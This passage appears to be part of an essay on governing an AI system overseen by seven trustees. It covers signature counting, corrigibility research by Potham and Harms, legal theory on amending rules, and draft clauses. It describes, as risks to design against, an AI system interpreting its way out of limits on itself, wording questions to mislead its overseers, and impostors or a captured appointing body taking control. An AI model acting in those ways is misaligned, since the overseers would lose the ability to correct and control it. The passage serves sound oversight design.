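
The system could apply the rule literally, so that the limit takes effect once five enrolled trustees have signed. Anyone can check the count, and the system has no room to interpret its way out of a restriction. But if the software treats "trustee" as "key on the list", a thief with five keys satisfies the rule, which nobody wanted. And if Rossi has an exact copy, the rule's wording doesn't determine which of them to count.

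The founders wanted five separate judgments, so a system that followed this purpose would refuse the thief's five stolen keys, much as a sensible judge applies an old statute to a machine its drafters never imagined. In the spending case, though, the system would be rejecting a limit on itself because of its own theory about what counts as a separate person. Even if the theory were right, the trustees would have no good way to tell whether the system was using it as an excuse.

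The system could instead refer the question to people through a channel they set up before the problem arose, such as a meeting with the registrar. If the system has noticed something important about the shared adviser, the trustees can consider it without giving the system the final word. But the system must know whom to ask, and that may be what is in doubt. It also writes the question, and could mislead people with its wording. If it asked too often, they might approve its suggestions out of habit, as users of coding agents do.

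The best arrangement combines two of these. The system refers the question and follows the letter while it waits, and its doubts never delay a change that restricts it. The spending limit would take effect on schedule, and the trustees would discuss their adviser afterward.

Designers also have to tell such a system who its overseers are. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose training an AI model with the single overriding goal of helping designated people, called the principal, to understand, correct and control it. Corrigibility here means readiness to accept correction. The model could get its information about the principal from a long conversation, a written description, further training, a learned set of numbers added to each input, or an outside database. Potham and Harms plan to compare these methods for accuracy, stability, ease of updating and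 resistance to manipulation.

For the trustees, an outside record is probably best. The registrar can sign it, auditors can read it, and a new trustee can be added to it the same day. A representation stored in the model's internal numbers is harder to inspect, and an impostor might gradually change one built up through conversation. None of these methods proves that the person giving instructions is the one on record, so the system still needs the ordinary tests.

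Potham and Harms include training examples in which a model has several principals. If they disagree about making a new drug, the model chooses the less drastic option and doesn't make it. If some of them tell it to stop obeying another, it refuses unless all agree and understand the consequences. If one wants to alter it alone and orders it to shut down, it warns the others and then shuts down.

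The shutdown example fits the trustees' emergency procedure, in which a few people can stop the system but changing it requires more. It also shows why the administrator must control installation, since a system that is switched off can't object to unauthorized changes. Requiring everyone's consent to a removal would work badly for the trustees, because a trustee who had disappeared or sold her vote could keep her seat forever. The examples illustrate intended behavior and are not test results, and Potham and Harms leave systems with several principals to future work. In an interview recorded in October 2025, Harms told Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, that the plan was "extremely dangerous" and that slowing AI development would be wiser.

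### Who approves a change to the approval rule

The trustees will sometimes need to change the tests, for instance to replace a broken signature scheme, and that change also needs authentication. If the new tests could authenticate it, a forger could propose a test that accepts only his own key and then approve it with that key. So the old tests must authenticate the change. But the old tests came from an earlier decision, and so on back to a first decision that no earlier test authenticated.

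In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described how legal systems end such a chain. The last link is a rule for recognizing law that officials accept and use in practice, though no further rule makes it valid. For the trustees, the chain ends with the document that appointed them and the meetings at which the registrar enrolled them. People can examine the document and question the witnesses, but they can't prove from the trustees' own rules that the appointing body had the right to appoint anyone.

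The Danish jurist Alf Ross raised another puzzle in 1969. If an amendment rule authorizes a replacement that contradicts it, the new rule seems to draw its authority from a rule it denies. Setting a date for the change removes most of the practical difficulty, because the old rule governs until midnight on that day and the new one governs afterward, so the two never apply to the same vote.

Old tests can also become too weak to authenticate their replacements, as P-256 signatures may already be. The rule therefore needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the failing test, such as a meeting in person. But switching too early could lock everyone out if the new test is faulty, so the trustees should show that it works before they retire the old one.

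The approval rule also needs more protection than an ordinary rule. Otherwise, five trustees could lower the number of required approvals to three, and any three trustees could then do whatever they liked. Requiring six approvals for such a change helps only if repealing that requirement also takes six. If five trustees could repeal it, they could then lower the number as before.

### Drafting the trustees' rule

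The rule can attach a seat to a named person or to an office, such as the head of a certain university. A name is easy to check, but the seat will be empty when that person dies. If the seat belongs to an office, the next holder takes it automatically, but whoever controls the appointment controls the seat, and the university may merge or abolish the post. It is safer to number the seats and let the appointing body choose a named person for each.

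These clauses would join the ones on AI agents:

1. **Seats.** There are seven seats. Each belongs to the living human being whom the appointing body named and the registrar enrolled in person. A key, an account, an AI agent or a predictive model is never a trustee.
2. **Counting.** Each seat has one approval, however many keys, agents or copies act for it. Five seats must approve a change, even when some are empty. The administrator counts whole approvals, never probabilities.
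3. **Succession.** A trustee leaves on death, resignation, removal by the appointing body or the end of a four-year term. No trustee may choose her own successor. The appointing body may fill at most two seats a year, except after a death or a finding of incapacity. If the appointing body ceases to exist, a court named in advance takes over its role.
4. **Yearly visit.** Each trustee visits the registrar once a year, shows that she has both her devices, and declares that nobody else can use them.
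5. **Separate judgment.** For each change, the registrar draws three trustees by lot. They study it without AI help.
6. **Incapacity.** If two independent doctors find that a trustee can't do the work, the appointing body suspends her. Any approval she has given to a change not yet installed lapses. Nobody votes for her, and she returns if she recovers before her term ends.
7. **Copies.** If more than one being claims to be the same trustee, the seat is suspended. The appointing body may recognize one claimant or none.
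8. **Doubt.** If a word in these rules no longer fits the facts, the AI system and the administrator keep to its meaning when the trustees adopted it. They report the problem to the trustees, the registrar and the appointing body, who meet in person. If the old meaning gives no answer, a change that would give the system more power waits. One that would give it less goes ahead if five undisputed seats approve it. The system's own view of who is a trustee never affects the count.
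9. **Changing these clauses.** Six seats must approve, using the tests then in force, and thirty days must pass. The same six must also complete a trial with any new test. If an old test is no longer reliable, they vote in person before the registrar and two outside witnesses. This clause applies to itself.

The second clause can stop all changes if three seats are empty, because only four trustees remain. Lowering the quorum when seats are empty would avoid the delay but give a faction a reason to drive colleagues out. The trustees can accept the delay because three of them can still halt the system's payments in an emergency.

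This draft gives the appointing body a great deal of power. Anyone who took control of it could replace trustees as their terms ended. With at most two ordinary appointments a year, filling five seats would take until the third year, which would give the remaining trustees time to warn the public or go to court. The exception for death and incapacity is the weak point, since a captured body could hire compliant doctors. A court should therefore choose the doctors, and no more than one seat a year should change hands on medical grounds without the court's consent.
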